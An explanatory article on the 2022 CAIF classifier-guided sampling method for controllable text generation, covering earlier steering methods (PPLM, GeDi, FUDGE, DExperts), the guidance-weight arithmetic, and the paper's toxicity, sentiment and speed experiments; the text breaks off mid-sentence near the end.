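# "Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation" (2022) and its CAIF sampling method

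## How language models were steered before 2022

Controllable text generation means making a language model produce fluent text with a chosen property, such as low toxicity or positive sentiment. In *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation*, four researchers at Tinkoff, a Russian online bank, proposed a simple way to do this (Sitdikov, Balagansky et al., 2022). They used an ordinary text classifier to reweight the most likely next words at each step of generation, and named the method CAIF sampling, from "classifier guided sampling". The "experts" in the title are the small language models that earlier researchers had used to steer larger ones.

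*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides methods by when they act. Some change the model in training, through retraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Others leave the trained model unchanged and act while it generates text, through the prompt, the hidden states or the choice of each next word. CAIF acts on the choice of each next word.

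### How a model picks the next token

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the unfinished text so far, the prefix, the network computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, usually 1. A lower T concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. The program samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again.

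Sampling from a language model's full next-token distribution produces poor text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens. Each is improbable, but together they have enough probability that sampling eventually picks one, and the text becomes incoherent. When they always chose the most likely token instead, 74% of the passages they generated from GPT-2 Large ended in a repetition loop.

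The usual remedy is to exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as "nucleus sampling", keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. This set is larger when more continuations are plausible.

Researchers commonly judge the fluency of generated text by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under some reference model. A perplexity of 12 means, roughly, that the reference model was as uncertain at each step as if it faced 12 equally likely tokens. Most steering papers treat lower perplexity as better, but Holtzman and colleagues argued that the right target is the perplexity of human text, which was 12.38 in their data. Perplexity was 1.50 for greedy decoding, 6.88 for top-k sampling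 with k = 40, 13.13 for top-p sampling with p = 0.95, and 22.73 for unrestricted sampling. A small k therefore lowers perplexity even without steering, which complicates comparisons between methods that truncate differently.

### Toxic text and the price of retraining

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, was trained only to predict web text, some of which is toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often language models produce toxic text. They cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half, gave the first halves to five language models as prompts, and sampled 25 continuations of each. They scored the continuations with the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 48% of the non-toxic prompts, and GPT-3 did so for 50%. Later papers report this share as the "toxicity probability".

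The same classifier rated 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents as toxic. Gehman and colleagues traced at least 40,000 of the training documents to links posted on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined. The classifier's errors affect all of these toxicity figures. Its scores correlated with the researchers' own judgments of GPT-2 text at only 0.65, and detectors of this kind overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities.

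Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on about 150,000 non-toxic documents, which lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 48% to 23%. Banning a list of swearwords lowered it only to 43%. But further training costs money, and a developer has to repeat it for each new model and often for each new property. Liu, Sap and colleagues wrote in *DExperts* (2021) that retraining was becoming infeasible for most researchers as models reached hundreds of billions of parameters. Outsiders also could not freely retrain GPT-3, because OpenAI offered it through an interface that showed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Changing the decoding avoided both the expense of retraining and the limits on access, provided the method needed only output probabilities.

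### Bayes' rule and its cost

Most of the decoding methods start from one line of probability theory. Let s be the prefix, w a candidate next token and a the property wanted in the text. Bayes' rule gives

p(w | s, a) = p(w | s) · p(a | s + w) / p(a | s)

The denominator is the same for every candidate w, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

p(w | s, a) ∝ p(w | s) · p(a | s + w)

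The first factor is the language model's ordinary output. The second is a classifier's estimate of the probability that text beginning with s + w has the property. Suppose the prefix is "The party was", and the language model gives "awful" a probability of 0.10 and "lovely" 0.05. If a sentiment classifier estimates the probability of positive text as 0.1 after "awful" and 0.9 after "lovely", the products are 0.010 and 0.045. This makes "lovely" four and a half times as likely as "awful", up from half as likely, without changing the language model's weights.

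Researchers call this weighted decoding. Many strengthen the steering by raising the classifier's term to a power α, called the guidance weight. The formula follows from Bayes' rule only when α = 1, so using any other value is a practical adjustment.

The second factor depends on w, so the classifier has to process s + w separately for every w in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so choosing one token takes about 50,000 classifier calls, and a 20-token continuation takes a million. A standard toxicity test, with 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, would take some 250 billion. Each method below either avoids this computation or reduces it.

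### Five methods, 2019 to 2021

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a language model on texts that each began with a control code naming their source or kind, such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror, Reviews or Legal. The model learned p(text | code) directly, so a user can steer it by typing a code, without a classifier. Given the opening words "My neighbor is", the model wrote a complaint about a jerk next door with the Relationships code, and described a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool with the Legal code.

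Generating text with CTRL takes no more compute than with any other model of the same size, but training its 1.63 billion parameters took 140 GB of text and about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips. The set of codes is fixed at training time, and each code is tied to the source of its training text. When Liu and colleagues used CTRL's codes for five-star reviews to continue neutral prompts from the web, only 62% of the continuations were positive, compared with 50% for unsteered GPT-2.

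**PPLM.** Three months later Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, started from Bayes' rule but did not score candidates one by one. They used a classifier's gradient, which indicates how to change the network's internal state so that the property becomes more probable. A transformer stores its reading of the prefix as a set of key and value vectors, H. Before each token, PPLM adds a correction ΔH and improves it in small steps:

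ΔH ← ΔH + step · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

where γ controls how far the size of the gradient is normalised. After 3 to 10 such steps the model computes its next-token probabilities from the altered state. Left unchecked, this drifts into nonsense that happens to satisfy the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, and mixed the old and new distributions before sampling.

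PPLM's attribute model can be tiny, such as a list of topic words or a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute. But generation is slow, because every token needs several forward and backward passes through the large model. Gehman and colleagues timed PPLM at 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone.

It is hard to say how well PPLM reduces toxicity, because two studies got very different results. Gehman and colleagues found it the best of the methods they tested, with a toxicity probability of 17% on non-toxic prompts. Liu and colleagues used a larger GPT-2 and measured 51.8% with PPLM, against 52.0% with no steering. Gehman's team drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM because it was so slow, which left fewer chances for a toxic one to appear. Liu's team had to retrain PPLM's classifier to fit the larger model. Either difference could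 explain part of the gap.

Dathathri and colleagues also tested a simple form of weighted decoding. Human judges found the requested sentiment in 19% of its samples, compared with 40% for PPLM when it drew one sample at a time. The researchers concluded that shifting hidden states works better than reweighting outputs.

**GeDi.** Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021), in *GeDi*, whose method first circulated in 2020, removed most of the cost by replacing the classifier with a small language model of the CTRL type. They trained it with two codes, one for the wanted class a and one for its opposite, ā. A language model gives probabilities for all possible next tokens in a single pass, so two passes, one under each code, supply everything needed to classify every candidate. For a text s + w of t tokens:

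p(a | s + w) = P(s + w | a)^(1/t) / [ P(s + w | a)^(1/t) + P(s + w | ā)^(1/t) ]

The result then enters the weighted-decoding formula with an exponent ω greater than 1:

p(w | s, a) ∝ p(w | s) · p(a | s + w)^ω

Without the power 1/t, evidence would accumulate over a long text until every candidate scored almost exactly 0 or 1, and the weights would no longer distinguish between them. In the paper's toy example, "amazing" has probability 0.09 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative one, so it scores 0.9. "Cinematic" is equally likely under both and scores 0.5. A model trained on film reviews favours film vocabulary under either code, but the ratio cancels that preference, so GeDi avoids CTRL's tendency to carry over vocabulary from the training source.

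GeDi was practical because it needed two passes instead of 50,000. Guiding the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL with a 345-million-parameter GeDi model took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without guidance and 3.116 with PPLM.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) kept a real classifier but reduced the computation by scoring only the 200 tokens that the language model rated most likely at each step. CAIF relies on a similar shortcut. Limiting the candidates seems to weaken control only slightly. In a topic-control test, success, measured as the average number of held-out topic words per text, was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400. With small recurrent networks as classifiers, FUDGE generated a set of 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM needed a few hours.

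Yang and Klein also trained their classifier on unfinished texts, because a classifier trained only on whole texts has not learned to judge half a sentence. They cut every training text at every possible point and labelled each fragment with the property of the finished text, so the classifier estimates how the text will turn out. This helped the system write couplets. To rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable, for example, it first generated "pretty", which left room for "clear" at the end of the line. It completed 44% of couplets correctly, compared with none for PPLM.

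Yang and Klein chose not to use an exponent because it departs from Bayes' rule. Their method also needs a classifier trained specifically for it, including on text fragments. Sentiment and toxicity classifiers from public repositories usually haven't had this training.

**DExperts.** A few weeks after FUDGE, Liu and colleagues dropped the explicit classifier again. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments, the expert, and another on toxic ones, the anti-expert, and added the difference between their logits to the logits of the base model:

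p(w | s, a) = softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert. In terms of probabilities this is

p(w | s, a) ∝ p(w | s) · [ P⁺(w | s) / P⁻(w | s) ]^α

A token's score rises if the expert assigns it a higher probability than the anti-expert does. Liu and colleagues first apply top-p truncation to the base model's distribution, so that the experts cannot bring back tokens to which the base model gives low probability.

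Three models run at once, each making one pass per token. Generating a 20-token continuation took between 0.19 and 0.33 seconds depending on the size of the experts, compared with 0.09 for GPT-2 alone, 0.28 for GeDi and 25 for PPLM. Fine-tuning the experts for three minutes on only about 650 toxic comments reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Small experts detoxified as well as large ones, though the text was somewhat less fluent as measured by perplexity.

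### Better, or only faster?

By 2021 the strongest results came from generative experts, which are language models trained on text with or without the property being controlled. Liu and colleagues drew the general conclusion from these results that combining the probabilities of language models directly steers text better than using the models to estimate the probability of a class.

DExperts, like GeDi, weights tokens by a classifier, though its classifier is implicit. By Bayes' rule, the ratio P⁺/P⁻ equals the odds of the wanted class given s + w, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every w. DExperts uses these odds where GeDi uses the probability of the class. A probability cannot exceed 1, so GeDi can barely separate two candidates that both look safe, while odds have no upper limit and can still separate them. Some of the advantage of DExperts may come from this difference in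 weighting, and that part would be weak evidence on whether a classifier has to be built out of language models.

Krause and colleagues had more direct evidence. They tried an ordinary classifier small enough to match GeDi's speed, and it steered less well than GeDi. But it was a very small recurrent network, and a weak classifier of any type can be expected to steer poorly. Neither team tested a full-sized pretrained classifier, because scoring the whole vocabulary with one was infeasible.

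Sitdikov and colleagues suspected that researchers had chosen small language models mostly for speed. They use the term "free-form classifier" for any ready-made text classifier that isn't derived from a language model. At the time, a search of the model repository Hugging Face found about 10,000 text classifiers and, under the search term "topic", 23 conditional language models. If free-form classifiers could be made fast enough, most of those 10,000 would become candidates for steering. No one had yet tested whether they would steer as well as the generative experts.

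## How CAIF sampling works

Sitdikov and colleagues posted their paper on the preprint server arXiv on 15 May 2022 and revised it twice. The 27 June version added a way to save computation by using the classifier only where the language model is uncertain. The 11 November version added a discussion of FUDGE, the earlier method most like theirs. They also presented the work as a poster in a workshop on transfer learning for language processing at NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference.

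The team put a public demo on Hugging Face, tinkoff-ai's *caif*, where visitors could pick one of three language models and one of three classifiers, type a prompt and set the strength of the steering. The demo later stopped working, and both its original page and the page under the account's newer name, t-bank-ai's *caif*, showed a runtime error. Tinkoff Bank changed its name to TBank in July 2024, Interfax reported in *Tinkoff Bank changes name to TBank* (2024).

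Sitdikov and colleagues chose free-form classifiers partly because many were available ready-made, and partly because they doubted that a generative expert was necessary. If the language models in GeDi and DExperts contribute only a way to classify candidate tokens, a model trained as a classifier might work as well or better.

### One step of generation

CAIF changes only the choice of the next token. The demo and the paper's speed test both used j = 100 and k = 20, and with those settings one step runs as follows:

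1. The language model processes the prefix s and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The program keeps the 100 most likely tokens.
2. The program appends each of these tokens to the prefix, which makes 100 texts that differ only in their last token.
3. The classifier processes all 100 texts and returns, for each, the probability p(c | s + w) that the text belongs to some class c, such as "toxic".
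4. The program computes a score for each candidate: log p(w | s) + α · log p(c | s + w).
5. It keeps the 20 candidates with the highest scores, converts the scores back into probabilities that sum to one, and samples one token.

The sampler appends the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the steps. Adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so step 4 is the weighted-decoding formula with α as the guidance weight.

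CAIF first keeps the 100 tokens that the language model ranks highest, which excludes words that fit the desired attribute but make no sense after the prefix. It cuts these to 20 only after reweighting them with the classifier, so a token that the language model ranked 90th can still make the final 20, or even come first, if reweighting raises its probability enough. Ordinary top-k sampling with k = 20 would have discarded that token. CAIF never considers a token ranked 101st, however harmless, so if all 100 candidates are bad, it can only choose the least bad of them. Yang and Klein named the same kind of cut, at 200 tokens, as one reason why FUDGE cannot guarantee that its output has the desired property.

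The first cut also makes the method practical, because it reduces the number of classifications about 500-fold compared with scoring GPT-2's full vocabulary. The standard toxicity test still requires 500 million classifications, which is a lot of computation for a classifier the size of BERT, a widely used text-processing network with over a hundred million parameters. But the classifier can process the 100 texts of one step as a single batch.

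CAIF needs only the language model's most likely tokens and their probabilities, not its gradients or hidden states. A cutoff of 100 tokens matches the number that OpenAI's GPT-3 interface showed at the time, so in principle someone outside OpenAI could have used CAIF to steer GPT-3, though each token would have required a separate request.

CAIF also places few requirements on the classifier, because the classifier receives plain text. The program converts each candidate from the language model's tokens into text, then splits that text into the classifier's own tokens. Yang and Klein specify that FUDGE's classifier must share the language model's tokens, and the experts in GeDi and DExperts need the same vocabulary as the model they steer, because those methods combine probabilities token by token. Without the plain-text step, a classifier built on BERT could not steer GPT-2 without retraining.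 The demo offered three off-the-shelf classifiers, which scored the toxicity of comments, the sentiment of film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. Later researchers examined whether a classifier trained on whole texts gives sensible scores to unfinished sentences.

### The sign and size of the guidance weight

When α is zero, the classifier has no effect. Positive values favour tokens that make class c more probable, and negative values favour tokens that make it less probable, so one toxicity classifier can steer a model towards or away from toxic text. The demo hid the positive values behind a checkbox, with a warning that they would force the model to write toxic or abusive text.

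CAIF can steer text away from toxicity in two ways. If p is the classifier's probability that the text is toxic, CAIF can multiply each token's probability by p raised to a negative power, or by 1 − p, the probability that the text is not toxic, raised to a positive power. Both penalize toxic tokens, but they can give very different results.

This invented example has only three candidate tokens. Token A is the most likely and is fairly toxic, while B and C are harmless. The last four columns give each token's chance of selection, rounded to whole percentages.

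| Token | Model probability | Toxicity p | No steering | (1 − p)¹ | (1 − p)⁵ | p⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 67% | 45% | 2% | about 0% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 22% | 37% | 64% | 6% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 11% | 19% | 34% | 94% |

The column for (1 − p)¹ shows the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for text that is not toxic. Sampling from it still picks the toxic token almost half the time, which is why most researchers raise the exponent. At a power of 5, token A has almost no chance of being picked. B is still about twice as likely as C, as it was for the language model, because their classifier factors are similar (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 and 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95).

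With p⁻⁵, token A also disappears, but C is now 16 times as likely as B. The relative weighting of B and C depends only on the ratio of their toxicity scores. B's score is twice C's, so C's factor is 2⁵ = 32 times B's, which outweighs the higher probability the language model gives B. The negative power therefore keeps separating tokens that are all nearly harmless, and the factor has no upper limit. A fourth token with a toxicity of 0.001 would get 100,000 times C's factor. The result then depends heavily on whether the difference between 0.02 and 0.01 is meaningful, and a classifier that is very good at telling abuse from ordinary talk can still be unreliable about differences this small.

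At the toxic end, the negative power is instead the weaker rule. Between candidates with toxicities of 0.99 and 0.95, it favours the milder one by a factor of only 1.2, while (1 − p)⁵ favours it by about 3,000. So if an abusive word has already entered the prefix and every continuation scores close to 1, a negative power has little effect on which one is chosen. It works mainly by keeping text that starts out harmless from becoming toxic.

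The negative power is also no longer Bayesian conditioning on "not toxic", whatever the size of the exponent. Bayes' rule gives a different reading of it. If the classifier's probabilities agree with the language model's, then p(c | s + w) is proportional to p(w | s, c) / p(w | s), and a guidance weight of −5 amounts to

p(w | s) · [ p(w | s) / p(w | s, c) ]⁵

A token gains weight if it is less common in toxic text than in text generally. This is the DExperts formula with the unsteered model as the expert and the toxic model as the anti-expert. GeDi is closer to the (1 − p) version, so if CAIF does better than GeDi, the improvement may come partly from the different weighting and not only from the free-form classifier. DExperts is a fairer comparison on this point because its weights, like CAIF's, have no upper limit.

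Sitdikov and colleagues compared the negative power with the inverted probability on 1,000 prompts. They concluded from the samples' scores, not from a derivation, that α can be any real number. Earlier work had used only values above 1.

A few of the paper's samples from the smallest GPT-2 model give some idea of what a large negative weight does. Given the prompt "Her death was first", the model without steering wrote about a suicide later ruled a homicide, and about a strangling. At α = −3, the continuations were dull and plausible, saying that newspapers and a news agency had reported the death. At −5, one of the two samples said the death was "celebrated widely and passionately". At −10, both said it was "celebrated widely", in one case for the woman's accomplishments in science and public service. For another prompt, about a terror attack suspect, a sample at −10 had the suspect surrender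 and look forward to a family reunion.

Two samples per setting are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. The word "reported" is already harmless, but a strong enough negative α will still replace it with a word that the classifier scores as slightly more harmless, even when the sentence then stops making sense. The right α also depends on the classifier. The demo allowed values down to −5 with the toxicity classifier and −30 with the film-review classifier, so a value that works for one classifier is a poor guide to the right value for another.

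### Guiding only some of the steps

Even with 100 candidates, the classifier accounts for most of the computation during generation. It has to reprocess the whole growing text for every candidate at every step, while a generative expert can store its earlier computations and process one new token at a time. Sitdikov and colleagues proposed two ways to skip some of this work, both of which alternate guided steps with plain sampling.

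Periodic guidance uses the classifier at every n-th step, regardless of the text so far. It may therefore run 100 classifications at a step where the next word is almost certain. After "the United States of", for example, the language model assigns nearly all its probability to "America", so reweighting the remaining candidates has little effect.

Entropy guidance tries to avoid that waste. The entropy of the next-token distribution measures how uncertain the language model is:

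H = −Σ p(w | s) · log p(w | s)

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The entropy H is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The program computes H from the language model output it already has, and calls the classifier only if H is above a threshold. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 3.2 corresponds to a choice among about 25 equally likely tokens, and 5.0 to a choice among about 150.

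To estimate how much computation an entropy threshold saves, Sitdikov and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 from non-toxic prompts, recorded the entropy at each step, and counted the steps above each threshold. CAIF guides about 50% of steps at a threshold of 3.2 and about 20% at 5.0. These are rough estimates for GPT-2 with non-toxic prompts. A stronger model is usually less uncertain about the next word, so CAIF would guide fewer of its steps at the same thresholds.

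The demo has a chart of expected speed, based on the same measurements, that shows generation running twice as fast when half the steps are unguided and five times as fast when four fifths are. These figures reflect only the reduction in classifier calls. The language model still has to run at every step, so the overall speedup is smaller.

On the toxicity test, entropy guidance did slightly better than guidance at fixed intervals. The researchers considered the results at a threshold of 3.2 notable because the classifier was used in only half the steps. The small margin suggests that the number of guided steps matters more than which steps they are. Choosing steps by entropy helps only a little because entropy depends on how many continuations are plausible, and a step with few plausible continuations can still produce toxic text. Suppose the language model gives a swearword a probability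 of 60% and a harmless word 40%. The entropy is 0.67, far below either threshold, so the program samples without the classifier at the step where it would have been most useful. Once the swearword is in the text, a negative guidance weight can do little about it. According to the demo's notes, the text loses the desired property if the threshold is too high.

Sitdikov and colleagues cite *Locally Typical Sampling* by Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) for the idea of using entropy, but that paper supports it only loosely. A word's information content, −log p(w | s), is high when the word is surprising, and entropy is the expected information content of the next word. Meister and colleagues hypothesize that people find text natural when each word's information content is close to the entropy, so that words are neither much more predictable nor much more surprising than expected in context.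 Their sampler based on this principle produced fewer degenerate repetitions in summaries and stories than top-k or top-p sampling, at comparable quality. But the hypothesis is about which word to choose at a given level of entropy, and it doesn't imply that steering matters more when entropy is high. The argument for that is the commonsense one that a classifier can't change much where there is only one word to choose.

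*Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022), from the same month as the first version of CAIF, also argued against steering every step equally, but to improve fluency rather than speed. Weighted decoding tends to produce worse text as the guidance weight increases, which Gu, Feng and colleagues attributed to steering at the wrong positions. When they used PPLM to steer GPT-2 towards military topics from the opening "The potato", it wrote that the potato was "one of the world's first war weapons". After "first", GPT-2's own candidates were words like crops, vegetables and foods, but the controller forced in a military word that did not fit.

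Their remedy multiplies the guidance weight by a factor f that changes from position to position:

p(w | s) · p(a | s + w)^(α · f)

In the simple version, f is the total probability that the language model gives to a list of words related to the property, divided by a fixed threshold. f falls below 1 and weakens the steering when the model is unlikely to use any of these words, and rises above 1 and strengthens it when they are likely. A second version replaces the word list with a small trained network that estimates how relevant the next token will be to the property. In the earlier potato example, the text generated with the word list described the potato as one of the world's first major crops and introduced the military theme a sentence later, with the British navy.

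Gu and colleagues added this factor to PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts and measured how steeply perplexity rose as they strengthened positive sentiment. The word-list version cut the slope by more than half for all four methods, including from 72 to 18 for FUDGE. At its best setting, FUDGE's average probability of positive text rose from 52% to 58%, with perplexity almost unchanged. The sentiment test used only two openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", with 50 samples of each, so the exact figures may not carry over to other prompts.

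Entropy guidance amounts to a cruder factor of this kind, equal to 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The two rules often disagree. After "one of the world's first", many continuations are plausible and the entropy is probably high, so CAIF would apply its full guidance weight, while the method of Gu and colleagues would steer less because none of the likely words is military. CAIF can never choose a word outside the language model's top 100, which gives it some protection. But the guidance weight is the same at every guided step, so a large α can still push the text towards a word among those 100 that fits the classifier better than it fits the sentence.

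## The toxicity and sentiment experiments

Sitdikov and colleagues tested whether CAIF could steer GPT-2 Large to continue ordinary prompts without toxic language, and to continue neutral or negative prompts in a positive tone. They took the prompts and most of the procedure from the DExperts paper, and compared CAIF with PPLM, GeDi and DExperts. GPT-2 Large was already dated in 2022 and is far weaker than the models people use now.

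### The toxicity test

Each method generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. CAIF used 100 candidates, top-k sampling with k = 20 and a guidance weight of −5. The other methods used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, but the team also ran DExperts with k = 20 to match CAIF.

CAIF used toxic-bert, a public model that detects toxic comments, to guide generation. A different classifier, a RoBERTa model (a variant of BERT) trained to recognize offensive tweets, scored only the continuations. If toxic-bert had also been used for scoring, CAIF could have scored well just by exploiting toxic-bert's mistakes. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the steered model, computed the perplexities.

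| Method | Toxicity probability | Maximum toxicity | Mean toxicity | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no steering | 43.1 | 47.5 | 18.2 | 25.5 | 57.9 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| PPLM | 40.0 | 45.9 | 17.7 | 32.6 | 58.4 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| GeDi | 11.2 | 32.2 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 83.9 | 82.7 |
| DExperts | 7.5 | 29.7 | 13.9 | 32.4 | 58.0 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| DExperts (top-k) | 6.4 | 27.9 | 13.3 | 20.2 | 52.9 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
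| CAIF | 3.3 | 26.1 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 51.5 | 81.2 | 84.1 |

All columns except perplexity are percentages. Maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. The last three columns measure diversity as the number of distinct words, word pairs and word triples relative to the length of the text.

CAIF had the lowest perplexity and the lowest toxicity on all three measures. For 330 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of its 25 continuations was toxic, compared with 640 prompts for DExperts with top-k and 4,310 for GPT-2 without steering. The mean toxicity scores are much closer together, probably because most continuations are harmless whichever method produces them.

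### The effect of top-k sampling

CAIF's perplexity is 17.4 points lower than that of standard DExperts, but 70% of this gap comes from the sampling method rather than from the use of classifiers. Switching DExperts from top-p to top-k sampling lowered its perplexity from 32.4 to 20.2. It also slightly lowered the toxicity probability and made the text less varied. The fair comparison is therefore with top-k DExperts, and CAIF still does better, with a perplexity of 15.0 against 20.2 and about half the toxicity probability.

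The paper has no error bars, but chance is unlikely to explain that result. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error of each toxicity probability is 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, and the gap is 3.1. Chance is a bigger concern in the experiments on 1,000 prompts, where the standard error at similar rates would be 0.6 to 0.8 points. The slight advantage of entropy guidance over guidance at fixed intervals came from one of these smaller experiments.

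The comparison also covers only one guidance weight per method. Raising the weight in DExperts lowers toxicity but raises perplexity, so one result per method can't show which method is better across the range of weights.

CAIF's perplexity is also well below the 25.5 of unsteered GPT-2, but the table doesn't show whether guidance makes text more fluent, because it has no row for unsteered GPT-2 with top-k sampling. A later paper by Deng and Raffel (2023), *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, provides a rough substitute. They steered the same model with k = 20, and perplexity was between 12.5 and 12.7 at their three weakest settings and 20.0 at the strongest. Unsteered top-k sampling would therefore probably score about 12.5 on their scale. If the two papers' perplexities are comparable, CAIF's guidance raised perplexity from about 12.5 to 15.0.

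However, perplexities may not be comparable across papers. Deng and Raffel list 11.3 for unsteered GPT-2, while Liu and colleagues reported 25.5, although both used GPT-2 XL as the reference model.

### Human ratings and changes of meaning

In their toxicity test, Liu and colleagues paid raters to compare 960 pairs of continuations, with three raters for each pair. The raters chose which text was less toxic, which was more fluent, and which followed more naturally and logically from the prompt. They chose DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than they chose unsteered GPT-2, and rated the two equally fluent. Sitdikov and colleagues used no human raters, so all their evidence for CAIF comes from automatic scores.

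Whether a continuation follows from its prompt matters most for CAIF, because strong guidance can change what a text says. At a guidance weight of −5, the weight used in the main table, one continuation of "Her death was first" had people celebrating the death. In the other, a local news station reported the death, "but the coroner confirmed that she survived". Both continuations are grammatical and free of abuse, so a toxicity classifier should not penalize them, and perplexity measures how predictable the words are, not whether the story makes sense. These samples came from the smallest GPT-2 model. GPT-2 Large may contradict its prompts less often, but without human ratings there is no way to know how often it did so in the main test.

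### Results on toxic prompts

RealToxicityPrompts also contains toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the Perspective API's scale, which runs from 0 to 1. About 22,000 of the prompts they cut from these sentences scored above 0.5, the usual threshold for calling a text toxic.

Sitdikov and colleagues grouped prompts by toxicity score and compared CAIF with DExperts in each group. CAIF had a lower toxicity probability for prompts that scored below 0.75. Above that, DExperts was less toxic, but its perplexity rose sharply.

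The reversal is consistent with how the negative guidance weight works, since it has little effect once the text is so toxic that every candidate has a toxicity score close to 1. DExperts instead compares the probabilities that its two experts give to the next token, which can still differ widely after a toxic prompt.

### Sentiment control

The sentiment test used 5,000 neutral and 2,500 negative prompts that Liu and colleagues collected from web text. They called a prompt neutral if 12 or 13 of its 25 continuations by GPT-2 Large were positive, and negative if all 25 were negative. CAIF used a classifier trained on tweets to steer away from negative text, and a different classifier, trained on film reviews, scored the prompt and continuation together.

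This choice of classifiers probably did not favour CAIF. Liu and colleagues trained the experts in DExperts on film reviews from the same collection as the scoring classifier's training data, and GeDi's model was also trained on film reviews. CAIF's guiding classifier was trained on a different kind of text.

Sitdikov and colleagues reported the sentiment results only as curves. On both sets of prompts, CAIF produced a larger share of positive texts at lower perplexity than PPLM, GeDi and DExperts. Liu and colleagues had measured 94% positive texts for DExperts on neutral prompts and 36% on negative ones, so the negative prompts left far more room for improvement. The curves cover several guidance weights, so they are better evidence than results from a single weight. But Sitdikov and colleagues do not mention running DExperts with top-k sampling in the sentiment experiment, so some of CAIF's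 perplexity advantage may again come from truncation.

Entropy guidance with a threshold of 3.2, which leaves about half the steps unguided, did better than full guidance on negative prompts. It also matched full guidance on neutral prompts, but needed larger guidance weights to do so. The researchers tried weights as strong as −40 with the higher thresholds, but stopped at −10 when they guided every step. Strong guidance at half the steps may steer the text about as much overall as milder guidance at every step.

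Liu and colleagues had also tested the other direction, steering positive prompts toward negative text. Sitdikov and colleagues left that test out because of "possible concerns regarding its practicality and ethics". Liu and colleagues had found this direction easier than the reverse, and GeDi came close to DExperts at it.

### Speed and filtering

Sitdikov and colleagues timed CAIF, GeDi and DExperts on texts of 10, 20, 50 and 100 tokens, generating one text at a time and averaging over 100 runs. CAIF was the fastest for texts of up to 20 tokens, about as fast as the others up to 50 tokens, and slower beyond that.

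CAIF falls behind on longer texts because its classifier, unlike the generative experts, has to reprocess the whole text at every step. With 100 candidates per step, and leaving out the prompt, the classifier processes about 21,000 tokens for a 20-token text and 505,000 for a 100-token text, or 24 times as many for five times the length. Timing one text at a time probably helped CAIF, since a graphics processor generating a single text has spare capacity for the 100 candidates. A server handling many requests at once would have less.

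The researchers considered speed relatively unimportant. They wrote that, in practice, a dialogue system generates several candidate replies and filters them with a classifier. Steering each reply during generation would require far fewer candidates, which could make up for slower sampling.

That argument needs a comparison with filtering, which the paper does not include. A simple filter would generate 25 continuations with unsteered GPT-2 and keep the one that toxic-bert scores as least toxic. This takes 25 classifications, while CAIF needs 2,000 for a single 20-token continuation, though the filter has to run the language model 25 times as often. For 57% of the prompts in the main test, none of GPT-2's 25 continuations was toxic, and for many of the others a filter would probably have found a harmless one. It also would not have changed the language model's wording, so it could not have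 pushed a sentence towards a strange meaning.

Filtering would do much worse on the negative sentiment prompts. Liu and colleagues chose these prompts because all 25 continuations of each were negative, so a filter with 25 candidates would usually have nothing positive to keep. The case for steering each token is strongest when the language model rarely produces the wanted text without steering.

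### How much the scores depend on the classifier

The perplexities that Sitdikov and colleagues list for GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts with top-p sampling match those in the DExperts paper to the first decimal place. The diversity figures match too, apart from rounding. Liu and colleagues had released their generated texts, so the CAIF team very likely scored these same texts again with the new classifier. Deng and Raffel later rescored the same baselines with the Perspective API, in May and June 2023. Together, the three papers show how much the toxicity probability changes when only the scoring changes:

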